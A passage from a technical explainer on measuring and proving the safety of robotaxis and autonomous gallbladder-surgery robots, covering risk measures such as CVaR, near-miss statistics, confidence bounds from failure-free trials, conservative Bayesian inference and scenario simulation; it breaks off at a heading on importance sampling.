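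California stopped requiring disengagement reports in April 2026. Companies must instead report system failures, miles driven and "immobilizations", in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to drive or retrieve it. Companies with a testing permit must also report hard braking, which the rules define as a drop in speed of at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph) at a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared, for at least half a second.

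Hard braking can lead to rear-end crashes, and NHTSA investigated the robotaxi company Cruise over it in 2023. But braking hard is the right response to a child running into the road, and a car that failed to detect the child would not brake at all. The rule also covers only roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more, which excludes many of the streets where people walk and cycle.

### Value at risk and CVaR

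Counting crashes by severity produces several numbers. Engineers who need a single number, for example to choose between two designs, can score every outcome by how bad it is and then summarize the scores. The usual summary, the expected score, works like expected harm. Two other measures describe the worst trips.

Let Z be the cost of a trip and α a small fraction, such as 0.001. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, define value at risk (VaR) as the smallest cost that a trip exceeds with probability no greater than α:

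VaR_α(Z) = min { z : P(Z > z) ≤ α }

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of VaR over all fractions from 0 to α:

CVaR_α(Z) = (1/α) × ∫ VaR_t(Z) dt, for t from 0 to α

In a record of past trips, conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average harm across the worst fraction α of trips. Value at risk (VaR) is only the level of harm at which that fraction begins, so it doesn't reflect how much worse the harm gets beyond that point.

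Suppose two systems each make a million trips. System A has 1,000 incidents that cost 1 unit each, and system B has 10 that cost 100 each. Each system's total cost is 1,000 units, so each has an expected cost of 0.001 per trip. The tails are very different:

| Trips in the tail | α | VaR, A | VaR, B | CVaR, A | CVaR, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 10 | 0.00001 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100 |
| Worst 100 | 0.0001 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
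| Worst 1,000 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Over the worst ten trips, system B's CVaR is 100 times system A's, but B has the lower VaR. Only ten of B's million trips cause any harm, which is exactly the permitted fraction, so its VaR is zero however severe that harm is.

### Rules for a sensible risk measure

Majumdar and Pavone propose six axioms for any measure that a robot uses to assess risk. They imagine a Robot Certification Agency that makes each owner deposit enough money to cover what the robot might cost. The deposit is the robot's risk, and it should obey these rules:

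1. Monotonicity: if one robot never costs more than another, whatever happens, its deposit is no larger.
2. Translation invariance: a fixed extra cost raises the deposit by the same amount.
3. Positive homogeneity: multiplying every cost by some factor multiplies the deposit by that factor, as when the currency changes from dollars to cents.
4. Subadditivity: the deposit for two robots together is no larger than the sum of their separate deposits.
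5. Comonotone additivity: if two robots' costs always rise and fall together, the joint deposit equals that sum.
6. Law invariance: two tasks with the same probabilities of the same costs need the same deposit.

VaR breaks the fourth rule. Suppose two taxis each have an independent 0.8% chance of a crash that costs 100 units, and α is 1%. Each taxi has a VaR of zero, but the chance that at least one crashes is about 1.6%, so the pair has a VaR of 100. A company could exploit this by reporting its fleet in small parts, each with a VaR of zero.

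Another common measure, the average cost plus the variance, breaks the first rule. Majumdar and Pavone compare a controller whose four equally likely costs are 1, 2, 3 and 4 with one whose costs are 2, 2, 3 and 4. The first controller is never worse, but it gets a worse score (3.75 against 3.44) because its costs are more spread out, so a robot using this measure would choose the second.

The fifth rule is relevant to any taxi fleet whose cars all run the same software. Adding cars does not spread the risk of a shared bug, because the bug can affect all of them at once.

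CVaR satisfies all six rules, but so do expected cost and the cost of the worst possible outcome. The rules exclude some bad measures but don't determine how much weight to give the tail. Majumdar and Pavone cite a theorem that every measure satisfying the six rules is a weighted average of CVaRs at different values of α. Someone still has to choose the weights and, because the costs are in money, assign a monetary value to a death.

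The comparison depends heavily on α. In the example above, B looks 100 times as risky as A over the worst ten trips but equally risky over the worst thousand. A developer who chose α after seeing the results could get either answer, so the acceptance criterion has to specify α from the start.

Lack of data is a more serious problem. Suppose each system makes only 50,000 test trips. System A will have about 50 incidents. System B has about a 61% chance of having none, in which case its estimated CVaR is zero and it looks like the safer system. Expected cost has the same weakness, as the two surgical robots showed, but CVaR at a small α uses only the few worst trips. CVaR is probably more useful for comparing designs in simulation, where engineers can generate many severe cases, than for proving from road data that a car is safe.

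CVaR can also give contradictory assessments when a robot plans several steps ahead. Majumdar and Pavone describe a plan that is unacceptable when assessed at the start but acceptable when assessed after the first step, whatever the outcome of that step. A gallbladder robot that assessed its whole operation this way might not begin a procedure that it would have continued once underway. Engineers can avoid the contradiction by calculating risk one step at a time and combining the results, but the final number is harder to interpret.

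### Near misses

Surrogate safety measures use frequent events, such as near misses, to estimate the rate of rare ones. One such measure, time to collision, is the number of seconds until two road users hit each other if neither changes speed or direction. A car 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of two seconds. The measure suits a car approaching something ahead of it, but it can miss obvious danger. If two cars travel at 70 mph one metre apart, the gap is not closing, so their time to collision is infinite.

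Post-encroachment time is useful when road users' paths cross. It is the time between one road user leaving a patch of road and another arriving there. If a taxi reaches a spot in a junction 0.8 seconds after a cyclist leaves it, the post-encroachment time is 0.8 seconds. The measure uses their actual movements, so it needs no prediction, but it is undefined if the taxi stops before reaching the spot.

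Analysts usually count a near miss when one of these times falls below a threshold, such as 1.5 seconds. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) points out that this count alone does not give the probability of a crash. One way to estimate that probability is to assume a fixed ratio, say one crash for every 10,000 near misses, but the ratio has to come from crash records and may not hold for a different road or kind of driver.

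### From near misses to crashes

Extreme value theory avoids the fixed ratio. Hydrologists use it to estimate the height of a flood that nobody has yet seen from the heights of smaller ones. In traffic, the analyst estimates how often time to collision would reach zero from how often it comes close. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) uses a version called peaks over threshold:

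1. Put a minus sign in front of each time to collision, so that larger numbers are more dangerous and a crash is zero or above.
2. Choose a threshold u, such as −1.5 seconds, and keep only the encounters above it.
3. Fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the amounts by which they exceed u.
4. Read off the probability of exceeding u by enough to reach zero, and multiply it by the number of near misses expected in the period.

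Under the generalized Pareto distribution, the probability that a near miss exceeds the threshold by more than y is

(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the scale and ξ sets the shape of the tail. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ). With a threshold of −1.5 seconds, a crash means y = 1.5. If σ is 0.15 seconds, the predictions for 10,000 near misses are:

| Shape ξ | Predicted crashes |
|---|---|
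| −0.1 | 0 |
| −0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0.45 |
| 0.05 | 3.0 |
| 0.1 | 9.8 |

Although these inputs are invented, the prediction really is sensitive to the shape parameter ξ. A small change in ξ moves it from no crashes to nearly ten. When ξ is close to zero, its standard error is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of near misses. With 100 near misses, the standard error is about 0.1, which is too large to tell neighbouring rows of the table apart. With 10,000, it is about 0.01.

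A strict threshold leaves few near misses for fitting the model, while a loose one includes ordinary driving, which may follow a different pattern. An analyst should therefore repeat the calculation with several thresholds and distrust any prediction that changes much between them.

Another version keeps only the most dangerous moment of each encounter. *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (2025) applies it to a road corridor in Miami. At junctions, near misses between vehicles had an average time to collision of 1.62 seconds, and the lowest values were about 0.1 seconds. Because the data come so close to zero, which represents a collision, the fitted curve has to be extended only slightly to reach it. But the method finds these moments by projecting each vehicle's path forward, so the values depend partly on how the analyst assumes the vehicle will move.

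The method is attractive mainly because it can make predictions without crash data, although checking them still requires crash records. In an early application in 2006, Songchitruksa and Tarko related right-angle crashes at city junctions to post-encroachment times, according to *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018). *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* cites later studies in which extreme value models predicted crash frequency more accurately than regression did. This is encouraging for comparing junctions, but outperforming regression is a modest standard, and success with human traffic does not establish that the method works for a driverless fleet.

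The method is hard to apply to driverless cars because it assumes that danger increases smoothly from near miss to crash. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* states this as the theory's implicit assumption. It is plausible for human drivers who follow too closely, since the same habit causes both the near misses and the crashes. But suppose a driverless car gives a wide margin to every pedestrian it detects and fails to detect one in ten million. Its near misses all involve pedestrians it detected, so no curve fitted to them can predict what happens to the one it missed. A developer could halve the car's near misses by making it leave larger gaps, without fixing that fatal defect.

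Some harm also happens after the collision. In October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which stopped and then dragged the person 20 feet. Time to collision does not measure the danger of that second movement. For such hazards, a developer has to define and count the dangerous state, in this case a car moving with a person beneath it.

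### Measures for surgery

Bile duct injury is the outcome that matters most in gallbladder removal, but studies differ in which injuries they count. *Major iatrogenic bile duct injury during elective cholecystectomy* (Klos, Gregořík and colleagues, 2023) counts only major injuries that needed surgical reconstruction. *Surgical Repair of Bile Duct Injuries Due to Cholecystectomy* puts the incidence of all bile duct injuries at up to 1.5%, far above the 0.1% for major injuries in planned operations. A robot's developer could choose whichever rate for human surgeons made the robot look better. A count of reconstructions should also include worse outcomes, because it would otherwise miss patients who die before the repair.

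Overall complication rates hide duct injuries, as the composite score in Mullens and colleagues' study did. Grading complications by severity helps, and surgeons commonly use the Clavien–Dindo scale, which runs from grade I, a small departure from normal recovery, to grade V, death. Grade III means that the patient needed another procedure, and grade IV that the complication was life-threatening. The grade depends on the treatment the patient received, so a hospital that treats complications less will record lower grades. Grade III also includes both reopening an infected wound under general anaesthetic and reconstructing a bile duct, so duct injuries still need to be counted separately.

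Hospitals keep a separate list of "never events", such as operating on the wrong patient or leaving a sponge inside one. Ordinary precautions should prevent these failures, so a single case warrants an investigation. They are too rare to give a useful rate, and a hospital can keep its count at zero by failing to report them. The developer of a gallbladder robot might add cutting a duct before both clips are in place to the list.

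Conversion to open surgery, in which the surgeon abandons the keyhole approach for a large incision, is much more common. *Avoidance of bile duct injury in laparoscopic cholecystectomy with feasible intraoperative resources* (Ismaeil, 2024) used the conversion rate as one outcome in a study of 419 patients. The conversion rate has much the same flaw as disengagements. Converting is often the safe decision when the surgeon can't identify the anatomy, and a surgeon under pressure to convert less may carry on and cut the wrong duct. The same risk would apply to a robot whose developer rewarded it for rarely handing control back to a surgeon.

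Process measures record whether the surgeon took the right precautions. The best known for this operation is the critical view of safety, which Steven Strasberg introduced in 1995. Before cutting, the surgeon must clear the tissue from the triangle between the gallbladder, the liver and the bile duct, free the lower part of the gallbladder from the liver, and see exactly two structures entering the gallbladder. These should be the cystic duct and the cystic artery.

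The evidence that using the critical view of safety prevents injuries is suggestive but limited. *The critical view of safety during laparoscopic cholecystectomy* reports on 604 patients in 30 Italian surgical departments, 11 of whom had a bile duct injury or bleeding. Surgeons had not used the critical view in 54.6% of those 11 operations, compared with 25.8% of the other 593. That works out at about 3.8% of patients harmed without the critical view and 1.1% with it. But the comparison rests on 11 cases, and surgeons had used the critical view in five of them.

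Difficult anatomy may explain part of the difference. Nassar, Ng and colleagues (2020) note in *Achieving the critical view of safety in the difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy* that disease or unusual anatomy can make the view impossible to achieve. Those patients are probably also easier to injure, so they would have more injuries even if achieving the view did not prevent any.

A surgeon's own report is weak evidence that the surgeon achieved the critical view of safety. *Surgical Repair of Bile Duct Injuries Due to Cholecystectomy* says that about 20% of surgeons accepted the principles but struggled to meet all three criteria. In an Italian study, researchers asked surgeons for images and had an external auditor review them. A robot could save such an image before every cut, and someone other than its developer should judge whether the image meets the criteria. Even if every image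 passed, this would show only that the robot took the precaution, so the developer would still have to count the injuries.

### What regulators collect

American regulators mostly collect reports of individual events. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains the federal crash-reporting order for automated vehicles. Companies must report a crash within five days if it kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag, requires a tow truck or involves hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. Many crashes that only damage property go into a monthly report.

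NHTSA declined to require reports of near misses because they would create extra work for companies. It also does not collect total mileage under the order, because it describes the order as an early warning of defects and not a basis for comparing companies. Calculating rates by severity therefore requires mileage from another source, such as reports under California's new rules or figures from the companies themselves, which Waymo publishes voluntarily.

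Neither the federal order nor California's reporting rules require time to collision, post-encroachment time or CVaR, which remain tools for engineers and researchers. Majumdar and Pavone note that in banking, by contrast, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, replaced VaR with CVaR for market risk in 2014.

The FDA requires manufacturers of surgical robots to report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. If a robot cut without the critical view but injured nobody, its manufacturer would have to report the event only if it counted as such a malfunction.

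## Calculating how much evidence a claim needs

After defining a failure and setting a limit on its rate, a developer has to show that the machine stays below that limit. The amount of testing this takes depends on the limit and on how confident the developer wants to be, and it can be calculated before the first trial. For road deaths, the test requires at least hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

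### A record with no failures

Suppose a robot performs n operations, and each has the same probability p of failing, whatever happened in the others. The chance of no failures at all is (1 − p)^n. A robot with a high p would probably fail at least once, so a clean record is evidence against a high p. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

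(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

| Operations without a failure | Exact bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31.2% | 37.5% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 0.1% |

The bound is the highest failure rate that remains plausible, and the true rate may be far lower. A hundred operations without a failure are consistent with a robot that never fails and with one that fails almost 3% of the time.

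Driving has no natural unit like an operation, so analysts use the Poisson distribution, which describes events that occur at a steady average rate. If deaths occur at a rate of λ per mile, the chance of none in m miles is e^(−λm). Setting this to 0.05 gives λ = 2.996/m, or about 3/m again. The numerator rises from 3 to 4.7 after one death, 6.3 after two and 7.8 after three.

### How far a car would have to drive

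*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this calculation to the 2013 American traffic death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Waymo's fleet had driven nearly that far by June 2026, but only because it was already in service.

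Less confidence takes fewer miles. Car makers sometimes accept 50% confidence for components, and at that level about 64 million miles would be enough.

A good fleet could easily fail the 275-million-mile test. Cars four times as safe as human drivers would have only a 47% chance of driving that far without killing anyone, and cars ten times as safe would have a 74% chance. After one death, the fleet would need 435 million miles in total to support the same claim.

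Matching human drivers with a clean record is also the easiest of the three claims that Kalra and Paddock examined:

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no worse than the human rate, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate better than the human rate, if the cars are in fact 20% better | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

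To estimate a rate precisely, an analyst has to observe many failures. The relative error after x failures is about 1.96/√x, so limiting it to 20% requires (1.96/0.2)², or about 96 deaths. At human drivers' fatality rate, observing 96 deaths takes 8.8 billion miles of driving.

Showing an improvement is hard because chance variation can hide it. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths, and cars that were 20% safer would cause about 43. Chance alone can shift such counts enough to obscure that gap, so the test would detect the improvement only half the time. Driving the 11 billion miles in the table would raise the chance of detecting it to 80%, but would take more than 50 years at Waymo's 2026 pace of about 200 million miles a year.

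By the same formula, confirming a 10% improvement would take about 51 billion miles, which supports Koopman and Widen's objection that nobody could confirm an improvement that small when the cars first go on sale. Large improvements are much easier to confirm. If a fleet were four times as safe as human drivers, about 580 million miles of driving, or three years at Waymo's pace, would give a nearly 80% chance of confirming that it is safer than they are.

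All these distances are probably too short, because Kalra and Paddock treated the human death rate as exactly known. The rate changes from year to year, and it fell from 1.73 to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013. Allowing for error in the human rate would increase the miles required.

Testing injury rates takes far more practical distances, although most injuries are minor. The death rate from a single hazard is the hardest to test. The hypothetical taxi fleet's budget allowed one death per 6.7 billion miles from cars moving with a person beneath them, and supporting that figure directly would take 20 billion miles without such a death. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't establish safety by test driving alone and need other methods, such as simulation.

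### Eight gallbladders

Kim and colleagues built SRT-H, which is among the most impressive demonstrations of autonomous surgery so far. Its results show how little a small number of trials without failure can prove about safety. SRT-H is a learned policy that controls a da Vinci research robot. Instead of writing its rules for action by hand, the team fitted them to about 18,000 recorded demonstrations from more than 30 pig gallbladders.

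SRT-H has a high-level planner and a low-level policy. Every three seconds, the planner looks at the latest camera frames and chooses an instruction in plain English, which the policy turns into about two seconds of movement. If the planner decides that something has gone wrong, it replaces the task instruction with a correction such as "move the left gripper closer to me". According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of the work, the planner was right 97% of the time about the next step and 95% of the time about whether a correction was necessary. It chose the right correction from 18 possibilities only 70% of the time, but it could choose again three seconds later.

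The 17 tasks that SRT-H performs differ greatly in risk. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists one grasp, six clip placements, two cuts and eight returns of the tool to its starting position. The two cuts carry the most risk because they are irreversible.

SRT-H completed all 17 tasks on each of eight test gallbladders, none of which it had seen in training. Each procedure took just over five minutes, according to the Guardian report quoted in Slashdot's *AI-Trained Surgical Robot Removes Pig Gallbladders Without Any Human Help*, and the robot corrected itself six times per procedure on average. In a preliminary comparison, it was nearly 41% slower than an expert surgeon, but its movements were shorter and smoother. For this comparison, the team had altered the instruments to make the same motions without clipping or cutting, so that the surgeon and robot could work on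 the same tissue.

People helped the robot by reloading its clips and changing its tools. In the team's training data, people had also dissected the tissue beforehand to expose the duct and artery, and had excluded about 10% of gallbladders because of abnormal anatomy, such as an artery crossing the duct. If the team chose the eight test organs in the same way, SRT-H never encountered the anatomy most likely to confuse a surgeon. ZME Science's *AI-Powered Surgical Robot Performed a Full Operation With Zero Help From Humans* notes that the test also involved no bleeding, breathing or fogged lenses, and that the cameras on the robot's wrists were too bulky for keyhole surgery.

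Even for prepared pig gallbladders, eight successes in eight operations put the upper bound on the failure rate at 31%. A robot with a 10% failure rate would have a 43% chance of succeeding in all eight.

Counting tasks or self-corrections instead of whole operations does not lower the upper bound on the failure rate per operation. Eight operations of 17 tasks each make 136 successful tasks, which gives an upper bound of about 2.2% per task. But if each of the 17 tasks failed 2.2% of the time, 31% of operations would include a failure. The roughly 48 successful self-corrections give an upper bound of about 6% per correction, and with six corrections per operation, the bound per operation is again 31%.

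The robot would need about 1,000 operations without a major duct injury to show that its injury rate is below the 0.3% that surgeons have in emergencies. It would need about 3,000 to show that its rate is below the 0.1% for planned operations, and about 6,000 to meet a target of half that rate. Testing the robot on a thousand pig gallbladders would be tedious but possible, though it would provide only indirect evidence about living people. No hospital should give a robot a thousand patients when its failure rate could plausibly be 31%. In supervised trials, a surgeon could stop the robot before a wrong cut, but the developer would have to count each rescue as a failure.

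There is some reason to suspect that failures would appear in a longer trial. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) evaluated the same policy with a simulator that generates video of the operation, and reported failures that included cutting the wrong tube. The simulator may have caused some of these failures, so they do not give a failure rate for the real robot.

Tests on living animals are smaller still. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026) describes a learned policy that removed the appendix from three of four live rabbits. In the fourth, a safety limit on the arm's joints stopped the robot before the policy had done anything. If the analyst excludes that animal because the policy never acted, the policy succeeded in all three remaining trials, and the upper bound on its failure rate is 63%. If the analyst counts the stop as a failure of the whole system, the bound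 is 75%. A hospital would care about the whole system, and the developer should decide before the trial how to count such events.

### Why testing cannot reach the lowest rates

Ricky Butler and George Finelli examined this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered software that may fail no more than about once in a billion hours, the level expected of critical aircraft systems. By the rule of three, showing this at 95% confidence takes 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 342,000 years for one system or 342 years for a thousand running at once.

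Having separate teams write several versions of the software and letting the versions vote may not reduce the testing needed. If each of two versions failed once in 100,000 hours and their failures were independent, they would fail together far less often. Butler and Finelli argued that confirming independence at such low rates would take as much testing as confirming the original claim. Programmers tend to find the same parts of a problem difficult, so their versions may well fail on the same inputs.

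Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Suppose an engineer initially gives every possible failure rate the same weight. After t hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another s hours is

t / (t + s)

When s equals t, this probability is one half. A thousand failure-free hours therefore justify only 50% confidence that the next thousand will also be failure-free. To be 99% confident, the engineer would need 99,000 failure-free hours. Littlewood and Strigini also considered other evidence, including the quality of the development process and the system's improvement over time, and found that none of it could close a gap that large.

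Driving is a less extreme case. At 30 mph, the American road death rate per hour of driving is about 360 times the aircraft figure, so a large fleet can gather enough evidence for a comparison with human drivers, but only after release.

### Adding justified prior confidence

The calculations so far leave out what an engineer knows about how the machine works, but Bayesian inference can include it. The engineer starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and updates them as test results arrive. The result is the probability that the machine meets its limit. The 95% in the classical calculation means instead that a machine worse than the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of producing the record.

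Choosing a prior is difficult when failures are rare, because the data may be too weak to correct a bad choice. An engineer may have grounds for being 90% sure that a car meets a design goal but no grounds for assigning a probability to every possible death rate. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) requires only the first kind of belief. It uses the prior that is least favourable to the claim among all those consistent with that belief.

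Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, a study that Strigini co-authored, give an example based on the same human death rate that Kalra and Paddock used:

1. The developer is 90% confident, before any road testing, that the car is at least 100 times as safe as human drivers. Its death rate would then be no more than 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per mile.
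2. The developer wants to be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as human drivers, with a rate no higher than 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile.
3. The least favourable prior puts 90% of the probability exactly on the design goal and the other 10% just above the human rate. A much more dangerous car would probably kill someone during the test and so be easy to rule out, whereas a car barely over the limit is the hardest to detect.
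4. Before the test, the odds that the car is good are 9 to 1. Over 69 million miles, the good car has a 99% chance of causing no deaths and the bad one a 47% chance. If there are none, the odds become 9 × (0.99 ÷ 0.47), or about 19 to 1, which is 95%.

The developer therefore needs 69 million miles instead of 275 million. With only 10% prior confidence, the requirement rises to 476 million. The formula can be used for other levels of confidence too:

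| Prior confidence in the design goal | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

In the last row, a developer who is 95% confident at the start can make the claim without driving at all. The method is therefore only as reliable as the argument for the prior, and an assessor should examine that argument at least as closely as the mileage.

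Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior on simple safety subsystems, such as one that stops the car, because engineers can verify these by conventional methods if they contain no machine learning. They would start by estimating from past experience what fraction of systems that passed similar checks proved to be free of dangerous faults. This is sensible, but few driverless cars have been in service long enough for such an estimate. Experience with railway signalling or nuclear shutdown systems may not transfer to cars, because stopping a car doesn't always make it safe.

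The same method could reduce the number of operations needed to support a safety claim about a gallbladder robot. If its developer had good grounds for 90% confidence that the robot injures no more than one patient in 10,000, about 830 operations without an injury would support the claim that it injures no more than one in 1,000. Without that prior confidence, the claim would require 3,000 such operations. Eight operations on pig gallbladders could not justify 90% confidence, though an independent check on every cut might help justify it.

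A single failure greatly increases the amount of evidence CBI requires. In the driving example, one death would raise the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion by the same formula, while the classical requirement would rise from 275 million to 435 million. After a death, the least favourable prior makes the good car almost perfect, with one death in 10¹⁵ miles, the lowest rate that Zhao and colleagues consider possible. A death is so unlikely with such a car that it is strong evidence that the car is the bad one. The 1.6 billion figure depends on that assumed minimum, so a developer should justify the minimum as carefully as the prior confidence.

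CBI also cannot support a claim stronger than the design goal, no matter how far the cars drive. The least favourable prior depends on the claim. A prior that gives a conservative estimate of the chance of exceeding a limit can give an overly optimistic estimate of the average death rate, so an analyst has to derive a new prior for each measure.

### When trials are not independent

All these calculations assume that the trials are independent. In practice, trials often share a potential cause of failure. Suppose a car's only dangerous fault is that it misreads certain junctions. If the fleet passes through 300 junctions a thousand times each without a crash, it has made 300,000 passes but tested only 300 junctions. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 1% on the share of junctions that the car misreads, and driving through the same junctions again will not lower it.

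Frequent measurements can also make evidence look stronger than it is. In the rabbit operations, the robot recorded the position of its cutting jaw ten times a second while the policy was burning tissue, and the jaw was closed in all 108 samples. If the samples were independent, they would put an upper bound of 2.7% on the chance of finding the jaw open. But they cover less than 11 seconds across three animals, and a jaw that is closed now will almost certainly be closed a tenth of a second later, so the number of animals is a much better guide to how much evidence there is.

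*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends CBI to tests whose results may be correlated. It adds a second unknown, the probability that one failure is immediately followed by another. If this probability is higher than the overall failure rate, failures come in clusters, and a long run without failures may mean only that no cluster has started yet.

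The strength of the evidence also depends on when the count starts. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers has a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. If its operator restarts the count after every death, the fleet will eventually drive that far without one. In ten separate attempts of that length, it would have a 40% chance of completing at least one without a death. Developers should therefore report every attempt, including those they ended because of a failure.

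### When conditions change

A failure rate applies to the mix of conditions in which the machine ran. Suppose a fleet drives 275 million miles without a death, and 1% of those miles are in snow. It has driven only 2.75 million miles in snow, so the upper bound on its death rate there is 109 per 100 million miles, or 100 times the human average. If the company then moves to a city where 20% of miles are in snow, the evidence cannot rule out an overall death rate 20 times the human average.

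The solution is to calculate a separate bound for each important condition, but this divides the miles into smaller groups. A developer can combine groups only by arguing that the differences between them do not matter. For example, two cities with similar roads, speeds and weather might reasonably count as one. Similar arguments are harder to make in surgery, because pigs differ from people and inflamed gallbladders differ from healthy ones. Injuries are more likely when the gallbladder is inflamed.

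### What an update does to the evidence

A software update can change a system's failure rate, so miles driven without a failure on the old version are evidence about the new one only if the developer gives a reason to think that the two have similar failure rates. At Waymo's pace, a fleet that updated its software every month would drive about 17 million miles with each version, far short of 275 million.

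Zhao and colleagues calculate how much evidence can carry over. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death and, with the 90% prior, has just met the 95% requirement. The number of further miles depends on how confident the developer is that the new version is no worse:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million |
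| 80% | about 170 million |

A developer who is certain that the new version is no worse than the old one can add the two versions' miles together. A doubt of only 1% raises the requirement by 19 million miles. At 80% confidence, the new version needs far more miles than the old one did, even though the developer now has more evidence. This is because the calculation for the old version started from a 90% belief that it met the design goal, while the calculation for the new one starts only from the belief that it is probably no worse than the old one.

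If the developer can justify the 90% belief for the new version directly, it may be better to start again without the old miles, which would require 69 million new ones. By the same formula, counting the old miles lowers the requirement below 69 million only when confidence in the update exceeds about 95%. A longer record for the old version can even increase the miles the new one needs, because it makes the old version look nearly perfect but leaves the doubt about whether the update introduced a fault.

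Several arguments can justify high confidence in an update. The most convincing is that the change cannot affect the hazard, for example because engineers changed only the passenger display and can show that it has no connection to the brakes. Another is that an unchanged safety subsystem prevents most of the possible deaths, whatever the main software does. Zhao and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason to treat the failure rate as roughly constant while the learned software changes. They call this treatment only a first approximation, because new software can make mistakes that the subsystem was not designed to catch. A developer can also test the new version on every dangerous situation in the old version's records. Passing these tests makes it less likely that the update has brought back a known fault, but the records contain no examples of faults that only the new version has.

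These arguments are weaker for a learned policy. Retraining a neural network may change its response to every input, including situations the new training data didn't cover. After retraining, SRT-H might clip more accurately but become slightly more likely to confuse the duct with the artery, and another eight successful operations would probably not reveal that increase.

Small doubts about each update also add up. Suppose a developer updates a car monthly and is 99% sure each time that the new version is no worse than the previous one. If the doubts are independent, the chance that none of the twelve updates in a year made the car worse is about 89%. Whatever approval the law requires for each update, the developer needs to compare the current version with the last one that had enough miles to support a claim of its own, not just with last month's.

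## Searching for rare failures before release

A developer who can't drive billions of miles before release can create dangerous situations, mostly in simulation, and see how the car handles them. For example, a simulator can run a scene in which a child runs into the road a thousand times in an afternoon. To turn the results into a failure rate, the developer also has to know how often such situations arise on real roads.

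### A catalogue of dangerous situations

Testing usually starts from a scenario catalogue, a list of situations the car must handle. Each entry has variable details, such as the speed of an oncoming car and the moment it turns. Waymo's collision-avoidance catalogue contains thousands of scenarios in which a car would probably have to brake or swerve urgently. Waymo takes them from human crash records, recordings of ordinary drivers and events its own cars encountered in testing.

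Simulations of these scenarios should include the car's perception. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) criticises earlier methods that ignored perception or replaced it with a single correction factor. A simulator that gives the driving software the exact position of every pedestrian can't show what happens when the cameras miss one. Track tests use real sensors and real light, but Waymo could not feasibly repeat many of them for every software release.

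Each scenario also needs a real-world frequency. If scenario 1 occurs r₁ times per million miles and the car crashes in a fraction P₁ of cases, then

crashes per million miles = r₁P₁ + r₂P₂ + r₃P₃ + …

With invented figures:

| Scenario | Times per million miles | Chance of a crash | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car ahead brakes hard | 500 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.005 |
| An oncoming car turns across the taxi's path | 20 | 1 in 200 | 0.1 |
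| A pedestrian steps out from behind a van | 5 | 1 in 50 | 0.1 |

The total is about 0.2 crashes per million miles. The same car would have 1.1 crashes per million miles in a city where pedestrians step out ten times as often. A pass rate for the whole catalogue would not show this difference, because that rate depends on how many tests of each kind the developer happened to include.

Accurate crash frequencies are hard to obtain. National crash databases are large but may not match the streets where the car will drive. In Chandler, Arizona, for example, crossing traffic causes a larger share of fatal crashes than in the rest of the Phoenix area. Local records match those streets better but contain fewer crashes. A type of crash that kills someone in the city once every 20 years, on average, has a 61% chance of being absent from a ten-year record.

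### The cost of plain random simulation

The simplest way to estimate a failure probability P is to draw the details of each run at random with their real frequencies, run the simulation n times, and divide the number of failures by n. The standard error of this estimate, as a fraction of P, is

√((1 − P)/(nP)) ≈ 1/√(nP)

For a relative error of 10%, nP must be 100, so the developer needs to see about 100 failures. If P is one in a million, that takes 10⁸ runs. At ten seconds a run, testing one version of the software in one scenario would take 32 years on one computer, or 12 days on a thousand.

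### Importance sampling

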